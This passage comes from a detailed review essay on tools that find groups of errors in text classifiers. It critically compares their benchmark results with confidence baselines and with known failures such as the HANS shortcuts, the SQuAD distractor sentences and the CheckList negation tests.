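Hua and colleagues tested Edisa on DEIM, their benchmark for slice discovery in text. It has nine datasets, each with three trained models: the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a later model of the same family. Besides CoLA and two versions of the Stanford sentiment data (SST-2, with two labels, and SST-5, with five), the datasets include:

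- MNLI, a collection of NLI pairs from many kinds of writing
- QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question
- QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora that may or may not mean the same thing
- three sets of online comments from a toxicity competition, on gender, race and religion

A method for flagging errors is only impressive if no simpler method does as well. The obvious comparison is the confidence baseline, which flags the same number of texts by choosing those where the model's confidence is lowest. It needs no slices, embeddings or validation data. The table shows how many of the flagged texts BERT misclassified.

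| Dataset | Texts Edisa flagged | Edisa | Confidence baseline | Domino | BERT's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 38 | 63.2% | 55.3% | 33.8% | 21.9% |
| QNLI | 313 | 60.1% | 53.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| QQP | 1,728 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 42.3% | 23.6% |
| SST-2 | 27 | 48.1% | 40.7% | 37.1% | 21.9% |
| MNLI | 530 | 61.1% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 35.3% |
| SST-5 | 667 | 59.5% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 51.5% |
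| Comments, gender | 1,160 | 65.4% | 50.2% | 70.1% | 43.5% |
| Comments, race | 1,049 | 73.6% | 48.6% | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Comments, religion | 135 | 87.4% | 48.6% | 53.2% | 17.4% |
| Average | | 63.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 31.2% |

Edisa leads confidence by 12 points on average, but by 26 on the three sets of comments and only 5 on the other six datasets. Its lead on SST-2 is 13 errors against 11, out of 27 sentences, and on MNLI it is 324 errors against 323. With RoBERTa on MNLI, confidence leads by 62.8% to 61.7%, and with ELECTRA the two tie at 57.3%.

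Over all 27 combinations of dataset and model, Edisa beat confidence in 19, often by a small margin, lost in five and tied in three. Domino's results are harder to compare because it flagged a different number of texts (74 on CoLA, for example), and Hua and colleagues matched the confidence baseline only to Edisa's number. They also tuned both programs only on CoLA with BERT. The tie between Domino and confidence at about 51% is therefore only approximate. The 48.6% in the religion row is a mistake, since no whole number of errors out of 135 gives that figure, and it looks like a copy of the figure above it.

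A limit on the confidence baseline explains much of the table. In a two-way task, a model picks the more probable label, so if its confidence matches its accuracy, it should be wrong at most half the time, even on the texts it is least sure about. The baseline is indeed around 50% on the two-way tasks. To do much better, a program has to find texts that the model gets wrong more often than right. Edisa's group of 135 comments on religion, 118 of which the model got wrong, is one example.

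The other big gains came from models that had barely learned the task. BERT was wrong on 43.5% of the comments on gender and 39.6% of those on race. ELECTRA was wrong on only 12.4% and 16.0%. On ELECTRA, Edisa scored lower than confidence on both topics, with 32.6% against 43.8% on gender and 43.8% against 44.7% on race. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few mistakes in the validation data for Edisa to learn a pattern from them. If so, the method works least well on accurate models, which are the ones people would use.

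Error coverage was also low. BERT misclassified 228 of the 1,043 sentences in the CoLA test set, and Edisa's 24 correct flags covered about 11% of those errors. On QNLI, the share was 13%.

Hua and colleagues then had the models decline to answer the flagged texts, which raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 4.0 points for BERT, 4.2 for RoBERTa and 1.2 for ELECTRA. For ELECTRA, declining the texts it was least confident about did almost as well, raising accuracy by only 0.05 points less. Switching the flagged predictions to another label raised BERT's accuracy by 2.8 points on average, but by only 0.4 if the comments are left out, and it lowered ELECTRA's by 0.2. In a test of BERT on QNLI, labelling the flagged examples for further training improved the model faster at first than labelling those it was least confident about, but the two methods reached similar accuracy after about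 16,000 examples.

### How much did the embeddings contribute?

Slice discovery assumes that texts with similar embeddings fail together. However, a version of Edisa that ignored the embeddings still did better than confidence, and giving them more weight did not help, which suggests that the assumption is incomplete.

Hua and colleagues removed parts of Edisa and tested it with BERT on CoLA and QNLI. Using only the predicted probabilities, Edisa still beat the confidence baseline by 3.8 points on CoLA and 3.9 on QNLI, because it had learned from the validation data which confidence ranges had the most errors. The full model beat the baseline by 7.9 and 7.0 points, so roughly half its advantage on these datasets came from using the confidence scores better, not from the content of the texts.

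They also varied the weight on the embedding and left the others alone. The default is 0.15.

| Weight on the embedding | CoLA: texts flagged | CoLA: errors among them | Confidence baseline | QNLI: texts flagged | QNLI: errors among them | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65 | 38% | 45% | 233 | 54% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 39 | 46% | 54% | 232 | 63% | 53% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 63% | 55% | 313 | 60% | 53% |
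| 0.2 | 58 | 50% | 48% | 312 | 59% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 43% | 43% | 315 | 59% | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 111 | 59% | 51% |

At full weight, Edisa flagged only one CoLA sentence, which BERT had classified correctly. On QNLI, a heavy weight lowered accuracy only slightly but cut the number of flagged texts by about two thirds. On CoLA, only two of the six settings beat confidence, and the best was the one Hua and colleagues had chosen by tuning on other CoLA data. Some of this is noise because so few sentences were flagged. The fall from 63% to 46% between neighbouring weights, for example, is a difference of about six sentences.

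They argue that a text's meaning has no simple relationship with whether a model classifies it correctly. If a program groups texts mostly by meaning, each slice has close to average accuracy, and few are inaccurate enough to count as error slices. The size of the embedding probably adds to the problem. Edisa compresses each embedding to 128 numbers, each of which adds a term to the log-likelihood, while a two-way prediction adds only one or two. At full weight the embedding outweighs everything else, but at a weight of 0.15 it counts for about as much as 19 numbers would.

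Putting too much weight on the error term λₑ also hurt results. With the weight set to 0.5 instead of the default 0.1, Edisa flagged 1,732 QNLI texts, and only 37% were errors, compared with 43% for confidence. Edisa had learned to rely on the correct labels, which it doesn't have for new text.

### Planting errors with a known feature

Predicting errors doesn't show whether a person could describe the group, so DEIM has a list of 38 features that software can detect. Some are simple, like length and rare words. Others are grammatical, such as negation, comparisons, quantifiers, reflexives like "himself" and deeply nested clauses. The rest concern content, such as whether a text mentions a religion or a gender.

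In one test, Hua and colleagues took every text that had a given feature and that the model got wrong, mixed in an equal number of random texts from the same dataset, and ran Edisa on the mixture. They measured what share of these errors ended up in Edisa's error slices (recall) and what share of the error slices these errors made up (precision). Because Edisa could use the labels in this test, they gave the error term ten times its earlier weight and the predicted probabilities a tenth of theirs. They therefore did not measure the coherence of the groups that predicted 63% of errors correctly.

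Averaged over the nine datasets, Edisa had a precision of 19% and a recall of 59%, compared with 19% and 54% for Domino. On SST-2, Edisa's precision was 9% and its recall 12%, so its error slices missed seven out of eight planted errors even though it had the labels. Its recall was much higher on CoLA (95%) and on the comments about gender (95%) and religion (96%). The text accompanying the results says Domino did better on SST-2, but in the table Edisa did better there, and Domino did slightly better on the comments about gender and race.

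The precision figures are hard to believe. If half the texts in the mixture are planted errors, putting every text into one error slice would give a precision of at least 50% and a recall of 100%. Edisa's 9% on SST-2 would mean that it selected planted errors far less often than chance. Only the gender comments, at 52%, are near that baseline. It's more likely that Hua and colleagues mixed or scored the data in a way they don't describe. I would put little weight on the 19%, and somewhat more on the recall, which doesn't depend on how many other texts were in the mixture.

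### What the slices contained on real data

Hua and colleagues also ran the programs on the original data, with nothing planted. For each error slice, they tested which features were significantly more common inside it than outside, then scored the slice for homogeneity and completeness on each of those features.

Their footnote on homogeneity is unclear. It takes the number of errors in the slice that have the feature and divides it by k, the symbol the paper uses elsewhere for a number of slices, which wouldn't give a share of anything. The measure only makes sense if k is the number of texts in the slice:

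homogeneity = errors in the slice with the feature ÷ all texts in the slice

completeness = errors in the slice with the feature ÷ all the model's errors with the feature

Even a perfect group scores below 100% on homogeneity, because texts that the model got right lower its score. The negated sentences in the invented table would score 32 ÷ 80, or 40%, although every one of them contains a negation, and their completeness would be 100%.

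| Dataset (BERT-style classifiers) | Edisa: homogeneity | Edisa: completeness | Domino: homogeneity | Domino: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 13% | 79% | 8% | 74% |
| QNLI | 4% | 60% | 3% | 67% |
| QQP | 4% | 68% | 10% | 67% |
| SST-2 | 2% | 57% | 2% | 69% |
| MNLI | 10% | 53% | 11% | 55% |
| Comments, race | 17% | 36% | 22% | 63% |
| Comments, religion | 41% | 52% | 27% | 50% |

Slices with high completeness and low homogeneity are large and mixed. On SST-2, a typical slice held more than half of the model's errors with some feature, but those errors made up only about one in 40 of its texts. Someone who read twenty texts from it would see no such errors about 60% of the time. On MNLI, they would see about two such errors in twenty texts. Only the comments about religion come close to being noticeable to a reader, with about eight in twenty.

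Hua and colleagues tested at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple tests, so the features they found are also less certain than they look. If a program returned ten unrelated error slices, a feature with no connection to the errors would pass the test in at least one of them up to 40% of the time. Edisa matched 50% of the grammatical and surface features to some slice on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, which isn't far above 40%.

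An Edisa slice can have a theme that isn't among the 38 features. A slice of favourable reviews by customers who had expected worse would score close to zero, though anyone can recognise such a review. The benchmark also assumes that one feature accounts for each slice, which Hua and colleagues list as a limitation. The low scores show that the groups seldom matched grammar, negation or the other listed properties, but a person might still have seen something else in them.

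### Fifteen students, sixty slices

Johnson and colleagues asked people what they saw in groups from Domino, from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and from a naive baseline. PlaneSpot uses the model's own last layer and confidence instead of Domino's outside embeddings. The baseline was a random sample of the photographs the model misclassified, which is what a developer would look at without any tool.

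The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and an error was an object it missed. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), every method supplied four slices, 60 in all. The participants were 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course or worked in machine learning or a related field. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For every slice, they looked at its top 20 photographs, with the model's misses marked, and wrote a hypothesis about the kind of picture the model did badly on. They also ticked the photographs that fitted the hypothesis and rated how hard it was to write. This took them 30 to 55 minutes and produced 180 hypotheses.

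The researchers then checked the hypotheses against other pictures. They used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the student's words. From these they picked by hand up to 40 that fitted. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object.

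| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that were correct | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs out of 20 that fitted the student's description | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino did clearly better than the random errors. PlaneSpot's advantage over them was not statistically significant, so a developer might have done as well with unsorted errors as with PlaneSpot. Students found both programs' groups easier to describe than the random errors, but their descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were not reliably more accurate.

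Within the programs' own slices, coherence also didn't make a student's hypothesis more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this follows from how the programs work. Suppose a model finds 83% of giraffes, and also 83% of the giraffes that stand next to zebras. In 100 photographs of giraffes next to zebras, it misses 17. A program looking for errors might put 15 of those 17 into a slice with five that the model got right. The student then sees 20 pictures of giraffes with zebras, on which the model is 25% accurate, and wrongly concludes that the model does worse when giraffes stand next to zebras.

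Three students saw each slice. All three described the same group, such as broccoli on pizza, for only a quarter of Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. Those slices may be coherent to each reader, but a team couldn't agree on what to fix.

Some details make the 73% less certain. Johnson and colleagues dropped 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. The reported standard errors imply that about 50 of the 60 baseline hypotheses remained, but only a little over 40 of the 60 from each program. The dropped hypotheses described rare things, and nobody knows how many were correct. The results also depend on the comparison photographs. The model found 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's typical pictures but 58% of all the broccoli in the dataset, so a hypothesis about broccoli could more easily count as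 correct when compared with the typical pictures. Fewer hypotheses counted as correct when the researchers used all the photographs of an object for comparison, but the three methods ranked in the same order under every variation they tried.

### Nobody ran the same study on text

The experts who used Errudite tested hypotheses about a text model, but they brought those hypotheses or found them in charts, and no program had grouped the errors for them. I know of no study from 2018 to 2023 that showed people slices discovered in text, asked what the model was getting wrong and then checked their answers on new examples. DEIM, the most thorough evaluation on text, involved no human readers. I would not assume that Domino's success with photographs holds for text, because a person can take in twenty pictures much faster than twenty texts. In DEIM, Domino was also worse than model confidence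 at flagging errors on most of the datasets.

The nearest equivalent, *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024), came later and used large language models. It clusters the validation texts by their embeddings and keeps the clusters on which the classifier does worse than average. One language model describes each cluster. Another checks the description against texts from inside and outside the cluster, and the first rewrites it, for up to five rounds. *DISCERN* accepts a description only if it fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other texts. This is a much stricter test of coherence than a significant p-value, and it was necessary because the first descriptions were often too vague and fitted several clusters.

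Menon and Srivastava then tested the descriptions on people. Users who read a description were over 25% better, in relative terms, at identifying new examples of the failure than users who saw sample texts from the cluster. This suggests that people had trouble working out for themselves what the texts in a cluster had in common. The test measured whether people could recognise a group in texts they hadn't seen, a part of coherence that the earlier text studies had skipped. But both sets of users worked from the same clusters, so the result doesn't show whether the clusters were any better than a random sample of errors, and PlaneSpot had not clearly done better in that comparison.

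## Did the tools find the failures that researchers already knew?

Nobody had a complete list of a real text classifier's weaknesses to check a slice-finding program against. As a rough substitute, there were several large failures that researchers documented between 2017 and 2020 in the kinds of models the tools analysed. In each case, the researchers suspected a weakness and then built data to test for it. A program that searches ordinary test data for weak spots might be expected to find at least some of the same failures.

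### Answering without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that the workers who wrote the hypotheses in NLI datasets had left clues to the labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and two-word phrases in a text, on the hypotheses alone. The task is meant to require the premise, and always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. The classifier got 67% of SNLI's test pairs right and 54% of MNLI's.

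The clues came from the workers' writing habits. For a contradiction, they often wrote that nobody was there or that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or an adjective. For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, just as the example in their instructions replaced "dogs" with "animals". "Animal" and "outdoors", both from that example, were among the five words most strongly tied to entailment.

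The researchers then split each test set into Easy pairs, which fastText got right, and Hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7% on its Hard ones. The Hard pairs are a failure group in ordinary test data, making up a third of the examples and about two thirds of the model's errors. However, like Errudite's distractor group, this group can't be used to flag new text, because placing a pair in it requires the correct label. Some of the gap may also come from mislabelled pairs, which fastText would tend to get "wrong". The model was also using the premise, since 72.7% is far above guessing.

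### Adding a sentence that is always true

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by reading 100 errors that a leading model had made on MNLI. They attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation, and found no clear cause for 26%. The word overlap errors included both answering "entailment" because the sentences shared many words and answering "neutral" because they shared few.

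To test these suspicions, they made new test data by editing MNLI's development pairs. One test added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged but lowers the overlap. Another added "and false is not true", which also brings in a negation. The accuracy of the model whose errors they had read fell from 74% to 47% on the overlap test and 40% on the negation test.

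From reading errors, Naik and colleagues had concluded that "not" pushes models towards "contradiction". Their negation test should then have produced more false contradictions, but it produced more false "neutral" answers, and they concluded that the drop in overlap mattered more than the negation. Each of the six models did score 3 to 10 points lower on the negation test than on the overlap test, but the phrase added in the negation test was also a word longer.

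Another test gave better evidence that high overlap misleads models. A program replaced one word in a sentence with its opposite, making pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The best model got 36% of these pairs right and the worst 6%, and about 86% of the errors were false entailments.

### HANS and its three shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) turned the suspicion about word overlap into three specific shortcuts that a model might use. It might answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or whenever the hypothesis is a complete phrase or clause of the premise. To build a test set called HANS, they wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of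 the templates and the wrong answer for the other half.

To make the test fair, they chose nouns and verbs that went together plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each kind of sentence the templates needed.

BERT had 84% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS, it and three older models were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT always answered that sentences like "The judge called the lawyer" entail ones like "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other templates, such as those with a clause after "if", where it was right 49% of the time. Online workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate on both answers (75% and 77%),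 so they weren't using the shortcuts.

### A failure with almost no examples

McCoy and colleagues also counted how many of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs supported each shortcut and how many contradicted it. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| Shortcut | A pair where it fails | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Error rate on these pairs if a model always follows it | Contradicting pairs expected in 10,000 test pairs |
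|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% | 6.6 |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 | 5.3% | 1.8 |
| Complete phrase or clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% | 1.5 |

A model that always followed the first shortcut would get about seven pairs in 10,000 wrong because of it. BERT makes about 1,600 errors on that many pairs, so a researcher who read 85 of those errors at random would have a 70% chance of seeing none of the seven. iSEA would discard any group with fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs, and even the smallest spotlight that d'Eon and colleagues tried would cover ten pairs.

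A developer who suspects the shortcut could write a slicing function for pairs whose hypothesis uses only the premise's words, but the result would be misleading. A model that blindly follows the shortcut would have an error rate of 10.8% on this slice, which is lower than BERT's 16% on MNLI as a whole, so the developer would conclude that the model handles such pairs well. Similarly, in the standard Robustness Gym report on SNLI, BERT did slightly better on pairs with high word overlap than it did overall.

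Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 are also poor evidence against the shortcut. In these pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get them right with a different shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that difference.

A tool that only regroups existing examples can't show a failure that has almost no examples in the data, whether the tool uses words, embeddings or a person's query. Jia and Liang (2017) had already pointed out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that hard subsets of existing data can only test phenomena that are moderately frequent in that data.

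The scarcity of examples was probably also why the models failed. McCoy and colleagues retrained them with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, and most then did very well on HANS, while BERT's MNLI score hardly changed. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra data, BERT did well on some of the missing ones but got 0% on passive sentences where the answer was "entailment". All the passive sentences in the extra data had the answer "non-entailment".

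### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang suspected that question-answering models looked for a sentence that resembled the question without checking whether it answered it. They tested this by adding a misleading sentence to the end of the passage, in four steps:

1. Change some of the question's words, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" asks about NBC and foreign distribution.
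2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five online workers fix the grammar, and three others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or could change the right answer.

Added sentences lowered the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. This test was harsh because it tried up to five versions of each sentence and kept the one that hurt the model most. With one version chosen at random, the average was 46.6. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on the random version, so the sentences rarely confused them. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6%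 of the time.

Errudite's users had tested a related suspicion, that BiDAF is distracted by other entities of the same type as the answer. In ordinary SQuAD passages, such entities barely lowered its accuracy. The two results are compatible because a passage often mentions several people but seldom contains a second sentence that matches the question almost word for word and is about something else.

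Adding the misleading sentences to BiDAF's training data raised its score on the distracting passages from 34.8 to 70.4, but the score dropped to 39.2 when Jia and Liang put the sentence at the start of the passage and used different false answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Naik and colleagues saw a similar drop with a model they retrained with "and false is not true", which scored 69% on that test and 49% when the added phrase was "green is not red".

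### CheckList: a list of things to suspect

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to make this way of working routine. Ribeiro and Wu had both worked on Errudite. Their new tool, CheckList, gives developers a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and three kinds of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple sentences with a known answer, which the developer can produce in bulk from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}."
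- **Invariance tests** make a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- **Directional tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more favourable.

The researchers tested three commercial sentiment services, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2's film reviews. These are the failure rates on three kinds of negation:

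| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

Ordinary test data showed little sign of the models' weakness on negation. About 18% of SST-2's validation sentences contain a negation. BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly, compared with 92.7% of all validation sentences, and RoBERTa 93.9%, compared with 94.8%. Sentences with negation were a large, coherent and obvious slice to check, but they weren't a failure group.

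The failure rates apply to particular constructions, not to negation in general. A template can produce hundreds of nearly identical sentences, so an 84.8% failure rate means that BERT usually misreads sentences of that form. It doesn't measure how often customers write such sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already had its own tests for negation and had been fixing errors that customers reported. It came up with about 30 tests, and there was time to run about 20. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the team found many previously unknown bugs, but they don't give a number.

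Their other study had comparison groups, unlike the Errudite study. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that judged whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. Six got no help, six got the list of abilities, and six got the list and the templates.

| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
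| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs the person thought worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of what kinds of problem to suspect. People who had the list found more than twice as many serious bugs as those without it, even though no program searched for them. The groups were small and participants rated their own bugs, but when someone else re-rated the bugs, the totals were nearly the same.

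### What the searches turned up

The papers that introduced the slice-finding tools didn't test them against these known failures, so the only evidence that the tools found any of them is in the examples the papers printed.

For NLI, the closest match is in the iSEA demonstration on MNLI's travel texts. Among the properties that Yuan and colleagues supplied in advance, low word overlap topped the list of those linked to errors. Naik and colleagues had already found mistakes on both low-overlap and high-overlap pairs by reading errors. The demonstration doesn't mention the high-overlap mistake, which HANS tests. iSEA's own search over words linked "island" to errors.

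Edisa couldn't have reported an overlap problem in DEIM, because none of the 38 features compares two texts, but it could have reported negation or length. Hua and colleagues write that Edisa linked 69% of the grammatical and surface features to some slice on MNLI, but they don't say which ones. When they planted errors with known features in MNLI, Edisa's error slices caught 35% of the errors and Domino's caught 14%.

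The searches on sentiment models found groups such as Spanish reviews, novels, chain restaurants and "isis", but none of the published groups was about negation. On SQuAD, the Spotlight's groups followed article topics, and none showed the misleading-sentence problem. One Errudite user did confirm that sentences sharing many words with the question caused errors, a weakness Jia and Liang had exploited two years earlier, but that user was looking for it.

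Programs that searched for patterns in the labels did better than those that searched for patterns in a model's errors. This may be because the pattern that misleads a model is much easier to find than the mistakes it causes. In the table of HANS shortcuts, 2,158 training pairs support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, had a program learn a grammar from the sentence pairs in a dataset. The grammar aligns the two sentences and treats one as an edited version of the other, with words kept, replaced, added or removed. The program then ranks these edits by how much information each gives about the label. In SNLI, pairs that replaced "man" with "woman", or changed the subject in a similar way, were labelled "contradiction" 91% of the time. Pairs that added phrases such as "to work" or "to buy"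 were usually labelled "neutral". Both patterns match writing habits that Gururangan and colleagues had described. On the Quora questions, the program recovered the known link between shared words and the label "same meaning". The grammar is designed to pair words across the two questions, so the program only had to find which pairings went with which label.

The computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling the length of both sentences multiplies the running time by 64. Friedman and colleagues therefore had to leave out about a fifth of SNLI and 30% of the Quora pairs.

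*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to describe how two groups of texts differ. The system shows GPT-3 five texts from each group and repeats this with other samples. A second model then checks the proposed descriptions on 400 random pairs of texts. On MNLI, the system rediscovered that "not" and "never" were clues to contradiction.

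Either search can suggest a pattern that a model might rely on, a step that had depended on a person's intuition. To prove that a trained model relies on the pattern, someone still has to build examples in which the pattern gives the wrong answer, as McCoy and colleagues did.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that searches for shortcuts and then trains the classifier to rely on them less. Ordinary BERT got only 9.5% of HANS's overlap pairs right when the answer wasn't "entailment". Training against clues found by a search over single words raised this to 40.1%, and UNMASK's richer search, which can combine features of both sentences, raised it to 54.3%. UNMASK's result varied by about 19 points between runs, so its lead over the simpler search is uncertain. Its 54.3% is also close to what guessing would give.

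Researchers also still use HANS to test much larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to measure whether a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has picked up the shortcuts from MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a new training method improved LLaMA and Qwen models on HANS, mostly on pairs where the answer isn't "entailment". Those models therefore still had room to improve on the pairs that BERT had failed. The researchers had trained them on a small part of MNLI, so the result reflects what models learn from that data more than how well the strongest current models reason when asked directly.

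## Why was text harder to group than images or tables?

Ordinary test data contained too few examples of the failures that HANS exposed for any search to find them. Scarcity wasn't the only problem, though, because Edisa also missed seven in eight of the errors that its developers had planted in SST-2. When Rajani and colleagues introduced SEAL in 2022, they wrote that recent discovery tools had focused on images, which are easier to visualise, and that error analysis for text was less explored and more challenging. Text posed five obstacles, and later tools built on language models have removed some of them.

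### Text has no columns

Slice Finder searched a census table that already had columns for education and marital status. Sentences come with no such labels, so someone has to compute each one, for example with a word list, a grammar parser or a program that tags names. Photographs have no columns either, so this explains why text was harder to group than tables, but not why it was harder to group than images.

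Every computed attribute contains mistakes, and they blur the slice. In the invented table, the model got 40% of the negated sentences wrong and 7.4% of the others. If only 60% of the sentences that a word list returns really contain a negation, the measured error rate is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 7.4% = 27%

Tagging mistakes distort a slice more when the tagger and the classifier fail on the same texts. A slice built from a word list that lacks the misspelling "isnt" will leave out sentences that contain it, and if the classifier also misreads "isnt", the slice will be missing some of the worst errors.

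Developers mostly measured what was easy to compute. Yang and colleagues looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluations of their models. Of 282 uses of a slicing rule, 124 relied on labels already in the data, 109 on a simple calculation such as length, and 46 on a text pattern. Only three used machine learning, to sort texts by topic. Yet researchers often wanted to study properties that are hard to capture in code. Yang and colleagues classified four of the eight causes of natural language inference errors found by Naik and colleagues as hard to capture this way, along with 32 of 41 CheckList tests.

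Their tool, SemSlicer, has language models do the tagging. The user types a criterion such as "Muslim", and the program works in four steps:

1. It turns the criterion into a yes/no question, which GPT-4 or a person can reword.
2. It clusters the data and takes one text from each of eight clusters, to get a varied set of examples.
3. GPT-4 answers the question for those eight texts.
4. Flan-T5, a smaller open model, reads the question and the eight answers, then says yes or no for every text in the dataset.

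Averaged over 26 slices, the question alone scored an F1 of 63.0. Adding the eight examples raised it to 71.6, and letting a person edit the question raised it to 75.9. Without human help, slicing 6,000 comments took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.70, while Yang and colleagues estimated that crowd workers would have cost $432. The F1 scores may be too low. When Yang and colleagues checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had included but the human tags had not, they thought 24 did belong, such as comments about "scripture" in the slice on Christians.

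According to the human tags, the classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. Using SemSlicer's tags instead identified all seven, plus one false positive. But SemSlicer's tags overstated the classifier's accuracy on five of the seven. For comments that mention women, accuracy was 87.3% by the human tags and 89.4% by SemSlicer's, compared with 93.5% overall.

All 26 criteria were topics, products or groups of people. None concerned grammar or the relation between two texts, so the test doesn't show whether a language model could have tagged the constructions in HANS. Today's models are much stronger than Flan-T5 and would probably do better. Tagging is therefore mostly no longer a problem, but a SemSlicer user still has to name the criterion.

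*UNMASK* describes a way to get the criteria from a language model too. The model writes each suspected shortcut as a short yes/no function, and the program runs the functions on the data and keeps those that pass a statistical test. This makes suggestions easy to check, but like slicing functions, these functions can only mark what a program can compute from the text.

### Embeddings group texts by topic

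Embeddings seemed to offer a way around the missing columns, because they need no attributes. The trouble is what they count as similar. Suppose an NLI model answers "entailment" to all three of these invented pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | What the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse did not wake the patient. | The nurse woke the patient. | Contradiction | The word "not" |
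| The patient woke the nurse. | The nurse woke the patient. | Neither | Who woke whom |
| The pilot did not open the door. | The pilot opened the door. | Contradiction | The word "not" |

A developer would want to group the pair about the nurse who did not wake the patient with the one about the pilot, because more training on negation might fix both. A program that clusters by general-purpose embeddings will probably group the two hospital pairs together, although the classifier gets them wrong for different reasons.

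There is good evidence that such embeddings give negation little weight. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to make a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. He then checked whether each embedding model placed the first sentence closer to its partner or to its negation. When people had judged the partner unrelated, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models. That isn't surprising, since "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the horse. But the negation was also closer in 51.57% of cases when people had judged the partner roughly equivalent, and in nearly a quarter when the partner was close to a paraphrase.

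In one example, people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both.

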